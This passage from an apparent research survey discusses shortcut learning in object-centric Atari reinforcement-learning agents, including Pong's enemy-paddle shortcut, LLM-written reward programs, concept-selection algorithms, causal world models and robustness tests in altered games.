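| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

In Freeway and Pong, the agents did almost as well as those trained on the real score. Asking for relations first seems to have helped, although the direct version also skipped the scaling step, and its failure in Freeway came from a bug that kept it from finding the player's chicken. (The paper's text describes the two versions as equivalent in Pong, which does not match these numbers.)

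Because the rewards are readable, some of their faults are easy to find. The Skiing program gives a reward of 0.5 at every step in which the skier is horizontally between a pair of flags, without checking whether the skier has reached them. An agent can therefore line up with a gate, stop and keep collecting reward, much like the first guided SCoBots in Skiing. The very low scores of agents trained on this reward would fit this behavior, but Kaufmann and colleagues do not describe what the agents did, and agents trained on the game's own reward also did worse than random play.

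The Pong program gives a reward of 0.1 when the ball touches either paddle, so the agent is also rewarded when the enemy returns its shot. Ten touches add up to 1.0, the reward for a scoring event, which could make long rallies more attractive than winning. The agents still won by about 16 points, so a questionable reward term does not always lead to bad play. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the model has to set reward sizes without knowing how often each event occurs. Related methods revise the reward based on training results, but OCALM does not.

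In Seaquest, the written reward may be closer to the designers' aim than the game's score. The goal in the description given to the model is to rescue divers, and the program gives a reward of 0.1 for touching a diver and 0.05 for hitting an enemy. The agents scored 672 points instead of 1,132, but the game does not reward each rescue, so an agent could lose points by spending its time on divers, as the description intends. Counting the rescued divers would show whether that happened.

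## Choosing concepts when nobody knows the shortcut

Pruning a SCoBot by hand works only if someone already suspects a particular cue. *CDE* (2025) notes that SCoBots and LICORICE both need people to define the concepts beforehand. Other researchers have tried to select concepts with an algorithm, test which concepts a finished policy uses, or learn which objects in a game affect which others. Whether such a method could detect the Pong shortcut depends mostly on the data it receives.

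### Two cues that agree

Suppose the training data consist of two moments. In both, the ball is approaching and the middle of the agent's paddle is at y = 110 (smaller y is higher up).

| Ball's height | Enemy's height | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62 | Up |
| 160 | 158 | Down |

"Move toward the ball's height" and "move toward the enemy's height" each give the best action both times, so any score calculated from the actions and rewards in these data is the same for both rules. More rows of the same kind would not distinguish the rules, but one row from LazyEnemy would. For example, with the ball at 60 and the enemy at 158, the two rules call for opposite actions.

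In general, if two cues lead to the same actions in every recorded state, a selection rule that uses only those records needs a tie-breaker, such as preferring the shorter formula. The tie-breaker may pick the intended cue, but nothing in the data makes this likely. Distinguishing the cues requires variation in the environment, a deliberate intervention, or prior knowledge of which cue matters.

In real Pong the ball and the enemy's paddle are at slightly different heights, so ordinary play gives a little evidence about which is the better cue. The pruned SCoBots won by 17.5 points, compared with a rough estimate of 13 for an agent that only copies the enemy's height. Training one agent without the ball and another without the enemy would therefore probably show that removing the ball lowers the score more. But this comparison favors the more accurate cue, which need not be the intended one.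 If the ball flickered badly enough, the enemy's paddle could be the more useful cue. In CoinRun the coin was next to the end wall in every training level, so the two cues could hardly be told apart.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a measure that helps to locate the missing data. It groups examples by the right answer and the suspected cue, then subtracts the average error from the error in the worst group. Pong would have four groups, depending on whether the ball and the enemy are each above or below the agent's paddle. In ordinary play, both are nearly always on the same side, so the two groups that matter, where they are on opposite sides, are almost empty.

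The agents in that study answer questions by searching the web or running Python code. In training, the factual questions, which typically required a search, came with a pair of answer tags. When the researchers added the tags to a math question, the agent searched the web instead of running code. They could design this test because they had planted the tags.

### Selecting concepts that affect decisions

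Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm that picks k concepts from a larger bank. Each concept is a yes-or-no statement, such as "the paddle is above the middle". A concept is relevant to decisions if dropping it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions. The algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), measures how much two states differ by their Q-distance:

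D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Suppose "up" has a value of 0.8 and "down" a value of −0.6 in the upper row of the table, and these values are swapped in the lower row. The Q-distance between the two states is 1.4, so an agent that cannot distinguish them will get a lower return. When every action has nearly the same value in both states, the distance is near 0 and confusing them does little harm.

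The abstraction error ε is the largest Q-distance between any two states that look identical under the chosen concepts. Raman and colleagues use an existing theorem to show that the best policy restricted to those concepts loses at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

in return, compared with the best policy overall. This is a weak guarantee. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 20,000ε, and if rewards lie between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than 200 in return anyway. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.01.

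They also prove that one version of DRS finds the k concepts with the smallest possible ε. That version must separate pairs of states strictly in order of Q-distance, starting with the largest. In the experiments they dropped this requirement, which had made results worse, so the proof does not cover the version they tested. The tested version instead requires the concepts to separate at least 75% of the pairs where the original policy acts differently in the two states.

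The agents could use only a quarter of the available concepts. With exact concept values, DRS beat the best of three simpler selection methods by 159% in CartPole (balancing a pole), 44% in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28% in a small grid world and 5% in Boxing. It did poorly in Pong, but well when a network predicted the concepts from images. In the grid world it consistently chose concepts for the direction the agent faces, which two of the simpler methods missed.

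Raman and colleagues also compared DRS with human choices on a collection of bird photographs, for which earlier researchers had picked 112 of 312 concepts by hand. DRS picked the same 112, but so did a simple method that prefers concepts true of about half the pictures. The match is therefore weak evidence for the value of the decision criterion.

### Whether the algorithm would keep the enemy's paddle

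The 228 candidate concepts for Pong include the enemy's height, its vertical speed and its offset from the ball. Raman and colleagues did not list the concepts that DRS selected or test the agents in altered games. The selection criterion gives some indication of which concepts DRS would select.

With exact values, "the ball is above my paddle" and "the enemy is above my paddle" separate the same states in the two-row table. Once DRS has selected one, the other adds nothing, but DRS does not favor the ball. A quarter of 228 is 57, which leaves room for both. The enemy's position also helps with aiming, so there is a legitimate reason to keep it, but keeping it leaves the shortcut available.

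Noisy detectors make the enemy a more attractive concept to choose. Raman and colleagues' second version for noisy detectors, DRS-log, estimates how reliably the chosen concepts separate two states. If a concept is read correctly 95% of the time and really differs between two states, its two readings differ with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. Adding a second concept that also differs between those states, with the same accuracy and independent errors, raises the chance that at least one pair of readings differs to 1 − 0.095², or about 0.991. DRS-log therefore gains from choosing two concepts that separate the same states.

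DRS also takes its Q-values and sampled states from an existing policy trained without concepts. If that policy follows the enemy, DRS will look for concepts that reproduce the policy's decisions. It therefore seems more likely to keep the enemy's paddle than to drop it, but checking this would require running DRS and listing the concepts it selects.

### Overriding and removing concepts

Researchers can also let an agent form its own concepts and then test what each one does. In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) did this with agents that play Go on a 7×7 board. He grouped a trained network's internal representations of board positions into 64 clusters and trained a second policy that receives only the cluster number. The clusters form a concept bottleneck, but they have labels such as C16 instead of names, so a person would have to look through the positions in C16 to guess what they have in common.

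Pravetz tested whether the concepts affect decisions by replacing the concept in each of 500 positions with five others in turn. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. Some effect was inevitable because the policy receives only the cluster number, so the percentage mainly shows how often two concepts lead to different moves.

He then disabled concepts one at a time by having the agent play a random legal move whenever that concept was active. The agent had won 100% of its games against GnuGo, a standard Go program. The table shows the largest drops in win rate.

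| Disabled concept | Share of positions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

The agent uses C47 about twice as often as C16 but depends on it much less, so counting how often each concept occurs would not show how much the agent depends on it. Pravetz also reports that disabling three other concepts raised the win rate, and suggests that these concepts encode bad habits. But a win rate of 100% cannot rise, so either the baseline for those comparisons was lower or the reported improvements are an error.

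Both tests measure whether a policy uses a concept. An agent that follows the enemy's paddle in Pong would pass them. Switching "enemy above" to "enemy below" would reverse its movement, and random moves in those states would lose it many points. The enemy's paddle would then rank among the agent's most important concepts, just as the ball would for an agent that plays properly. Deciding which concept *should* matter requires knowledge of the game that neither test provides.

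The Go experiments show that win rates can mislead. One agent's network put every position it met during play into a single cluster, so its policy received no information about the board, yet it still won 98% of its games. GnuGo seems to have a weakness on small boards that a fixed strategy can exploit. On Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle returns a ball, Prism's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz attributes this failure to clusters that do not capture the ball's motion, which would presumably be a problem in Pong too.

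### Learning that the ball drives the enemy

In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) start from the Pong shortcut and point out that describing a game as objects does not break the correlation between those objects. They want agents to have a causal world model, which also predicts correctly what happens when someone changes part of the game. An agent with such a model could work out where the ball will arrive even if the enemy stops moving.

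Their program, COMET, works from a recording of one game played by a person, about 8,000 steps long. The recording contains the objects on the screen and the console's memory. COMET then uses symbolic regression, a search for short formulas that fit the data:

1. It matches each object property to a memory cell. The ball's height, for example, is cell 54 minus 14.
2. It looks for a formula that gives each cell's next value. Cell 54 changes by the amount in cell 56.
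3. It repeats the search for every new cell that turns up in a formula.
4. A language model labels the cells, and identifies cell 56 as the ball's vertical speed.

COMET recovered the ball's motion correctly but not the enemy's. In the formula Dillies and colleagues print, the enemy's height also changes by the amount in cell 56, so the enemy copies the ball's vertical speed. The enemy actually moves toward the ball's height. The enemy and ball are almost always level in ordinary play, so both rules fit most of the data, and the regression selects the shorter one.

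The two rules give different results when the ball and the enemy are far apart. Suppose the enemy is at y = 142 and the ball is at y = 86, moving down. Under COMET's rule the enemy moves down, away from the ball, but under the real rule it moves up. COMET's rule also implies that changing the ball's height but not its speed would not affect the enemy. The extracted model therefore omits the relation that explains the shortcut.

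Dillies and colleagues propose two remedies. COMET could intervene by changing the ball's speed to see whether the enemy responds as predicted, or a language model could use prior knowledge to choose the more sensible rule. They edited memory cells by hand to check COMET's model, but COMET does not yet do this itself. They also did not train an agent with the model, so they have not shown that it leads to the better decisions mentioned in the title.

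Other work puts the interventions into the training data. *CITRIS* (2022) introduced Interventional Pong, a simplified simulation in which both paddles move toward the ball and the program sometimes sets the position of the ball or a paddle at random. If the ball jumps, the paddles start moving toward its new position, but if a paddle jumps, the ball flies on as before unless the two collide. These cases show the direction of the influence, which is hard to see in ordinary play. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) also holds that identifying a true causal model requires information about interventions. Assumptions about how the game works can sometimes replace this information, but they are again prior knowledge.

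*SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024) trains a model on several versions of an environment, such as Interventional Pong, with altered dynamics. The model receives a label for the version each recording comes from, but not for the object the researchers altered. Training penalizes every connection between objects, so a connection remains only if it improves the predictions. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) also found such a penalty essential for recovering the right connections in Interventional Pong. However, the penalty favors simpler models, and a preference for simplicity also misled COMET. The penalty helps when the data already contradict the simple but wrong model.

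### Models that are causal only in name

"Causal" sometimes has a much weaker meaning. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes STICA, an agent that learns objects from images and trains inside its own learned simulation of the environment. STICA computes a causality score between 0 and 1 for each object and multiplies the policy's attention to that object by the score. An object with a score of 0.1 keeps a tenth of its usual weight before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1.

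The agent learns these scores from its own experience and the reward. Nishimoto and Matsubara say they mean dependency between parts of the network, "not in the context of causal inference". The enemy's paddle in Pong predicts where to move, so it could easily get a high relevance score. STICA outperformed DreamerV3, a leading agent that does not divide the scene into objects, averaging 12.38 compared with 10.20 over eight tasks with simulated robots. But Nishimoto and Matsubara did not test it on Pong or on environments in which a familiar correlation breaks. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), whose method is also called COMET, uses similar learned relevance scores.

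Good play does not guarantee an accurate simulation either. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined the learned simulations of five agents whose Pong scores roughly match published results. The simulations made errors about whether the ball was visible, how it moved and how the game responded to actions.

### Using prior knowledge

CausalPPO, an algorithm in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), splits the state into core and spurious features and gives the policy only the core ones. Someone has to specify which features are spurious, so this is a form of pruning by hand.

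Leaving out the opponent can also mislead an agent that learns from another player's games. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) recorded an expert that could see the whole Pong screen, then trained agents on the recordings with the opponent masked. The expert tends to hit the ball toward the center only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so center shots look better in the masked recordings than they are. Adding more recordings of the same kind can't correct this.

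Li and colleagues handle this problem with a pessimistic estimate that assumes the worst outcome for every action the expert did not take. An importance map of the trained agent highlights the ball and the agent's own paddle. However, the agent never saw the opponent, so the map does not show that the method can reject the shortcut. The pruned SCoBots avoid the problem because they learn from their own play, and no hidden information influences their choice of shots.

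### Intervening on every object

Someone who can edit the game can test for shortcuts without first suspecting the enemy. Pong has three moving objects, so they could disturb each in turn and record how the agent responds. The number of tests grows with the number of objects, which is manageable even with twenty, but shortcuts that involve combinations of objects would take more tests.

A large drop in score would not always indicate a fault, because a good player also scores worse if the ball jumps about at random. Someone still has to judge which disturbances a competent player should be able to handle. Blüml and colleagues base this judgment on human performance. They look for changes to a game that leave people's scores the same or better, and treat a drop in an agent's score under those changes as evidence of a shortcut. This takes much less prior knowledge than naming the faulty cue,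 but it requires people to play the altered games.

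## Whether object-based agents hold up in altered Atari games

The HackAtari suite edits an Atari game's memory while it runs and contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. An agent trains on the original game and then plays an altered version without further training. Earlier tests made the games harder, so an agent might have failed only because it wasn't skilled enough. Blüml and colleagues avoid this problem by mostly using simplifications, which people should find easier or at least no harder than the original game.

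### Three easier games

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a highway, and a car that hits the chicken knocks it back. One variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, the NoDanger variation removes the monkeys and coconuts, which leaves a safe route to the joey. In Space Invaders, one variation moves the player's shields three pixels to the right, which people often do not notice. The table shows scores on the original game, followed by scores on the altered one.

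| Altered game | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, stopped cars | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no danger | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shifted shields | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

The DQN agents never crossed the road when the cars were stopped. They may have learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which a stopped car never does, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

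Pixel agents can score very highly in Kangaroo, possibly by punching monkeys instead of climbing to the joey. Without the monkeys, none of the six algorithms in the study scored more than 81 points, as one would expect if the agents had relied on the monkeys for points.

The altered version of Space Invaders offers the same ways to score, so a change in scoring opportunities can't explain the drop there. DQN lost about 91% of its lead over random play and PPO about 19%, so the effect of changing a few pixels varies greatly between algorithms.

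### The 2025 study

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, with one to four variations of each. They used six algorithms that learn from pixels (C51 was available for only 12 of the games) and several kinds of object-based agent. Most agents had trained for 200 million frames. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, split across three random seeds. The paper states that there are 30 variations in one place and 32 in another, and its list contains 32.

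To compare games with different scoring, the researchers calculate the relative change in each player's lead over random play:

change = (lead in altered game − lead in original game) / |lead in original game|

When the cars in Freeway stopped, PPO's lead fell from 31 to about 7 (−77%), while the lead for people rose from 17.7 to 35.3 (+99%).

Every kind of agent did significantly worse across the full set of variations. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based algorithms, but it still lost more than half of its lead in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Its normalized average on the altered games stayed above the level of professional players even though it scored 0 in the altered versions of Kangaroo, Bank Heist and Seaquest, so a high average can hide complete failures.

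### How people did

The human players were adults recruited online, not professional gamers. Each practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. They did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. By the study's own standard, those two variations are not simplifications. Still, people lost about 37% of their lead in the new maze, compared with 98% for PPO.

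The number of participants is also inconsistent. The appendix reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, while the main text gives both 128 and 134. If 128 is correct, there were only eight or nine people per game. Their scores also varied widely.

The comparison favors people because they had 15 minutes to get used to the altered game, while the agents could not learn anything from it. One River Raid variation allows the player to shoot only at unavoidable obstacles and rewards dodging. People's scores rose from 2,407 to 13,223, and some of that rise could come from working out the new rule as they played. The human scores are therefore good evidence that a variation is playable and not too difficult, but weaker evidence that people handle it correctly from the start.

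Some of the improvements also look larger than they are, because the formula does not adjust for games that award more points. In the altered version of Asterix, random play scores 2,063 instead of 219, about 9.4 times as much. If a person played as before and every score were multiplied by 9.4, their score would improve by about 840%. The measured improvement was about 1,510%, so people probably did play better, but much of the increase may come from the game awarding more points.

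### Object lists and masked images

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in the 2025 study, at 20%. They lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games that people played. The study also includes the agents that use OCCAM, a method that removes the background from images. Some of these agents receive binary masks, which show where the objects are but not what they look like.

| Altered game | Pixel PPO | Binary masks | SCoBots |
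|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, player colored red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | 51 → 51 |
| Breakout, player and ball colored red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 21 → 21 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 30 → 41 |
| Frostbite, floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 1,931 → 70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 7,225 → 357 | 4,227 → 548 | 3,620 → 90 |

Changes of color hardly affect either kind of object-based agent. This is unsurprising, because a list of positions or a binary mask stays the same when an object turns red. The benefit can still be large. A color change in River Raid lowered the pixel agent's score from 16,186 to 368, while the agent with binary masks went from 7,958 to 7,850. (The masked agents trained for only 40 million frames, which may partly explain their lower scores on some of the original games.)

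The agents did badly, however, when the gameplay changed. In Frostbite, the player jumps between floating blocks of ice. Lining the blocks up and holding them still made the game much easier for people, but all three kinds of agent in the table lost nearly all of their score. In the new maze, the SCoBots scored below random play. Their uncertainty range runs from 90 to 90, so they probably did almost the same thing in every episode, such as pushing against a wall that was not there before.

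In Freeway, the SCoBots scored more with the cars stopped than with the cars moving, but a neural network that also received an object list fell from 31 to 0. This suggests that the object list alone did not make the SCoBots robust. They also had a decision tree and relations between objects, and either could account for the difference. Pruning by a person could also have made them more robust, but Blüml and colleagues do not mention whether these SCoBots had been pruned. They compare scores and do not use the trees to trace each failure to a particular concept.

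### Positions relative to the player

An object list usually gives each position relative to a corner of the screen. Suppose Asterix is at row 1, column 0, and a cauldron he can collect is at row 1, column 5. Later he is at row 3, column 4, and a cauldron is at row 3, column 9. He should go right both times, but the agent receives different numbers and has to learn the same response again.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by describing every object relative to one chosen object, the anchor. They call the method ORCA, for Object-Relative Coordinates fixed to Anchor. In most Atari games the anchor is the player, and the method subtracts its position and velocity from those of each object:

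p′ = p(object) − p(anchor), v′ = v(object) − v(anchor)

The cauldron is now at (0, 5) in both situations, so the agent needs to learn the response only once. Shifting the whole picture by some amount b adds b to both positions, and it cancels out. An agent with these inputs therefore cannot react to the shift.

The researchers trained two kinds of network on 13 games, each with absolute and with relative positions. The plain network receives all the numbers in a fixed order, while the transformer treats the objects as an unordered set and learns how much each should influence the others. They call the transformer with relative positions ORBiT. On the original games, with scores normalized so that a human scores 1, the transformer scored 0.54 with absolute positions and 1.10 with relative ones, while the plain network scored 0.62 and 0.77. A pixel agent scored 0.69. A few games account for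 much of the difference between the two networks' gains, above all Asterix, where ORBiT averaged 213,542 and the transformer with absolute positions averaged 10,848.

They then tested the agents on HackAtari variations of ten games. ORBiT lost 4% of its score, the transformer with absolute positions lost 30%, and the plain network lost 62% with absolute positions but only 7% with relative positions.

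SCoBots already receive relative positions, since their directed distances are calculated with the same subtraction. The ORBiT results support that part of their design. But ORBiT makes its decisions with a neural network, so nobody can read off which distances it uses.

### Choosing the anchor

The benefit depends on choosing a relevant anchor. Derstroff and colleagues tested this in Tag, a simple game in which the agent chases one moving target among five moving distractors. They counted catches in 500 steps:

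| ORBiT's anchor in Tag | Catches |
|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 |
| Target | 20.7 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 |
| None (absolute positions) | 1.8 |

The landmark is the most informative anchor because it shows that resistance to shifts can't be what makes relative positions useful for learning. An agent anchored to it receives the same inputs when the whole scene shifts, but plays no better than the agent without an anchor. Because the landmark never moves, anchoring to it subtracts the same amount from every position, so the agent in effect still works with absolute positions. Relative positions seem to help because they directly describe what the player has to do, such as how far to go and in which direction. A person still has to pick the anchor, which requires some knowledge of the game, as pruning does.

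In a simulation of Foosball (table football), the most relevant object was the ball. The researchers trained five agents of each kind through self-play and paired every ORBiT agent with every rival. Transformers with absolute positions scored 73 of 50,000 goals against ORBiT, and plain networks with absolute positions scored 330. The transformers were rather weak opponents, since they also lost heavily to the plain networks. These matches show that relative positions help agents learn a difficult task, but they do not test for shortcuts because the researchers did not alter the game.

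### Hidden enemies and shifted screens in Pong

The 2026 study's Pong variation hides the enemy. The appendix also gives scores for a test that shifts the whole picture within its empty border without changing the game.

| Agent | Original Pong | Enemy hidden | Picture shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel network | 17 | 17 | −19 |
| Plain network, absolute positions | 18 | −19 | −9 |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 18 | −20 | −15 |
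| Plain network, relative positions | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ORBiT | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Both agents with absolute positions collapse when the enemy disappears, as the original SCoBots did. The agents with relative positions are unaffected, but the transformation does not guarantee this, because the enemy is still in their object list and, in ordinary play, its vertical distance from the agent's paddle is nearly the same as the ball's. It is unclear why these agents did not learn to depend on the enemy.

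The result also does not rule out every form of the shortcut. A policy might use the enemy's position when the enemy is visible and the ball's position when the enemy is hidden. That policy would do well with a hidden enemy but lose to one that stands still, as in LazyEnemy, which the 2026 study did not include.

The pixel agent's score is harder to reconcile with earlier work, in which pixel agents fell to the level of random play on NoEnemy. These five agents may not have learned the shortcut, or the two programs may hide the enemy differently. Derstroff and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy.

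### Why the pixel agents lost so little in 2026

Across all ten altered games, the pixel agents in the 2026 study lost only 7%. This seems to contradict the 2025 study, which found severe drops for agents of the same type. Four variations appear in both studies, and there the results mostly agree:

| Shared variation | PPO, 2025 study | PPO, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Amidar, pigs as enemies | 1,052 → 1,313 | 578 → 591 |
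| Boxing, switched positions | 99 → 57 | 92 → 91 |
| Frostbite, rearranged floes | 301 → 9 | 285 → 46 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 7,225 → 326 | 3,907 → 466 |

The results clearly differ only for Boxing, so much of the disagreement must come from the other variations and from how the studies summarize their results.

The 2026 study leaves out the color changes, LazyEnemy and the version of Kangaroo without monkeys, all of which caused severe drops in the 2025 study. For Kangaroo, it changes only where the player starts, and the pixel agent's score fell from 6,188 to 6,006. Both studies stop the cars in Freeway, but in different ways. The pixel agent's score fell from 31 to 8 in one study and stayed at 32 in the other. Small details of a variation can evidently determine whether an agent fails.

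The two studies also calculate losses differently. The 2026 study measures the share of its score that an agent keeps:

share kept = (altered score − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score)

It then reports the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results before averaging. This limits the effect of extreme values, but it can also hide a few complete failures. The pixel agent kept about 16% of its score in Frostbite and 12% in Ms. Pac-Man, and at least 85% in each of the other eight games. A plain average of the ten shares gives a loss of about 18% instead of 7% for the pixel agent, and about 12% instead of 4% for ORBiT, mainly because ORBiT also failed in the new maze, where its score fell from 2,449 to 214. The 2025 study uses interquartile means too, but its agents failed in so many games that discarding the lowest quarter of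 the results could not hide the failures.

ORBiT's 4% loss is therefore not comparable to the SCoBots' 20% loss. The 2026 study is better suited to comparing absolute and relative positions, because the agents using them received the same training and faced the same variations. Relative positions had a large advantage in that comparison.

### Rewriting the games

HackAtari can change only what a game keeps in its memory. It can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions are not stored there. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games in code that anyone can edit. A few lines of code can move the ladders, turn a bonus into a penalty or punish the player for punching. Moving the ladders would be a useful test for the guided SCoBots, whose added reward followed a fixed route through the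 level.

The rewritten games also run much faster, because thousands of copies can run at once on one graphics processor. Training for 100 million steps takes under an hour from pixels and under 17 minutes from object lists, which each game provides directly. This makes it practical to find a shortcut, change the training and test again on the same day.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of these games and tested them on modified versions. The agents did worse on most of the modifications, including simplifications. On several games, replacing only the images of the objects made pixel agents fail. These results extend the 2025 findings to a wider range of changes, using games with independently written code. The agents also learned the same shortcuts in Kangaroo and Bank Heist as in the original games.

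The researchers caution that some modifications are not meaningful tests because they change the objective or the best strategy. If a modified Kangaroo punishes punching, for instance, an agent that learned to punch under the old rules will lose points even if it understood the original game. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game dynamics and reward separately, and distinguishing easier versions from harder ones.

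### Overfitting or a wrong goal

The main objection to all these tests is that a low score may show only that the agent overfitted to the exact inputs it saw in training. Such an agent might have been pursuing the intended goal but failed to recognize the situation.

There is good evidence that agents can fail after changes that leave the game's task intact. Shifting the picture in Pong breaks no relation between the ball, the paddles and the score, but it lowered the pixel agent's result from 17 to −19. Object lists do not prevent the problem, since both agents with absolute positions also lost badly. The JAXtari paper reports that trained policies do not transfer directly even between two independently written simulators of the same game, because they are sensitive to minor implementation details. An agent's failure in an altered game is therefore weak evidence about its goal on its own.

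Blüml and colleagues reply that their variations simplify the games, so an agent that chose its actions for the right reasons would keep its score. This answers the objection that the altered games are too hard, at least for the 13 games in which people improved, but not the objection about overfitting, because an easier game can still produce inputs unlike those the network was trained on. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since an agent that depends on the exact color of its character has learned a shortcut but not necessarily a different goal.

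To help separate the two explanations, researchers could pair each change that breaks a suspected cue with a harmless control change that leaves every cue intact. An agent that handles the harmless change but fails when the cue breaks probably depends on the cue. The Pong scores from the 2026 study allow a rough version of this comparison if the shifted picture is treated as the harmless change. The agents with absolute positions fail both tests, so either the shortcut or general fragility could explain their collapse without the enemy. The agents with relative positions pass both. The pixel agent fails only when the picture shifts, which suggests that it overfit to the picture rather than relied on the enemy.

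Object-based agents are more suitable for such tests because their inputs already rule out some explanations. A SCoBot that fails in Frostbite can't have been confused by a new color. It may still have memorized exact positions, but its decision tree should help a person check this by showing whether the path behind a bad move tests an absolute position or a distance between two objects. In Kangaroo without monkeys, watching the agents would also help, because agents with different problems could all score 0. An agent that stays on the lowest floor and keeps punching at nothing has probably learned the wrong goal, while one that tries to climb and misses the ladder has a different problem.

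## What happens when objects and concepts are learned from pixels

The SCoBots in the Pong work received their objects from the game's memory, so a test of the ball's height used its actual height. An agent that works from a screen or a camera has to estimate that height with a network, which can miss the ball, misplace it or confuse it with something else. These errors can lower the agent's score and make its concepts misleading to read.

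### Reading objects from memory

*OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to list the objects in an Atari game. The first filters the screen by color. In Pong, the enemy's paddle has the same color as the scores, so the program also uses position, since the paddle stays between the white lines. The second reads the console's 128 bytes of memory and is about 50 times faster. To work out what each byte means, the researchers had people and programs play while the color filter tracked the objects. They looked for bytes that changed along with each object's position, then overwrote bytes to see what moved on the screen.

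The table compares the memory method with two networks that find objects without labels. SPOC is a later method from Delfosse's group. The F1 score combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects that the method finds), and 100 is perfect.

| Game | SPACE | SPOC | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Boxing | 24.5 | 70.5 | 90.1 |
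| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Average of seven games | 31.5 | 77.3 | 93.9 |

The memory method scores lower in Ms. Pac-Man partly because it keeps ghosts on the list when they flicker off the screen. If it does the same for the ball in Pong, flickering can't explain why the SCoBots learned to follow the enemy's paddle.

### Simulated detection errors

In the SCoBots paper, Delfosse and colleagues imitated an imperfect detector by adding errors to the object lists during training. Each object had a 5% chance of going missing, and each coordinate received random noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Scores fell noticeably only in Kangaroo. The paper does not explain why, but climbing a ladder probably requires more exact positioning than hitting a ball with a 16-pixel paddle.

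The test covered only neural action selectors, so it is unclear how well decision trees would perform. Real detection errors are likely to be worse than simulated ones. If misses are independent, an object goes missing three frames in a row only once in 8,000. But a real detector that misses the ball in one frame will often miss it in the next, because the two frames look almost the same.

Even this mild noise could encourage the Pong shortcut. In ordinary play, the enemy's height predicts the ball's height with a typical error of about 4 pixels. An agent with exact coordinates gains nothing from this, because it already knows where the ball is. With the added noise, the ball's own reading is off by 3 pixels, and the enemy's reading predicts the ball's height with an error of √(4² + 3²) = 5 pixels. If the errors are independent, the best estimate from a single frame combines both readings:

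0.74 × ball's reading + 0.26 × enemy's reading

The average has an error of about 2.6 pixels, so using the enemy's position makes the agent slightly more accurate. But in the LazyEnemy example, a weight of just 0.09 on the enemy was enough to make the agent miss the ball. An agent that learned this average would play ordinary Pong well but fail when the enemy stopped moving.

Delfosse and colleagues suggest adding a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction from the object's earlier motion. This would make the estimate of the ball's position more reliable and reduce the benefit of looking at the enemy. They do not report how the agents trained with noise performed on NoEnemy or LazyEnemy.

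### A SCoBot with a learned detector

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting built the first SCoBot that starts from pixels and trains all its learned parts, in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*. It works as follows:

1. SPACE divides the image into a grid. For each cell, it estimates whether there is an object, where it is and what it looks like. A second network has to rebuild the image from these estimates and a description of the background, so training needs no labels.
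2. Motion cues improve the detections. Pixels that differ from the usual background show where something is moving, and training shifts the detected positions toward them. Training also makes the descriptions of an object similar from one frame to the next.
3. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the descriptions into as many groups as the game has types of object.
4. A tracker matches each object to the nearest one in the previous frame, which gives its previous position.
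5. The usual functions compute the relations, and PPO trains a small network to select actions from them.
6. ECLAIRE, a rule-extraction algorithm, converts this network into if-then rules.

The detector learned from 2,048 short sequences of random play. Its clusters have no names, so the researchers used labeled objects from OCAtari to decide which was the ball and which was a paddle. The method is therefore not completely unsupervised, although the labels only name the clusters.

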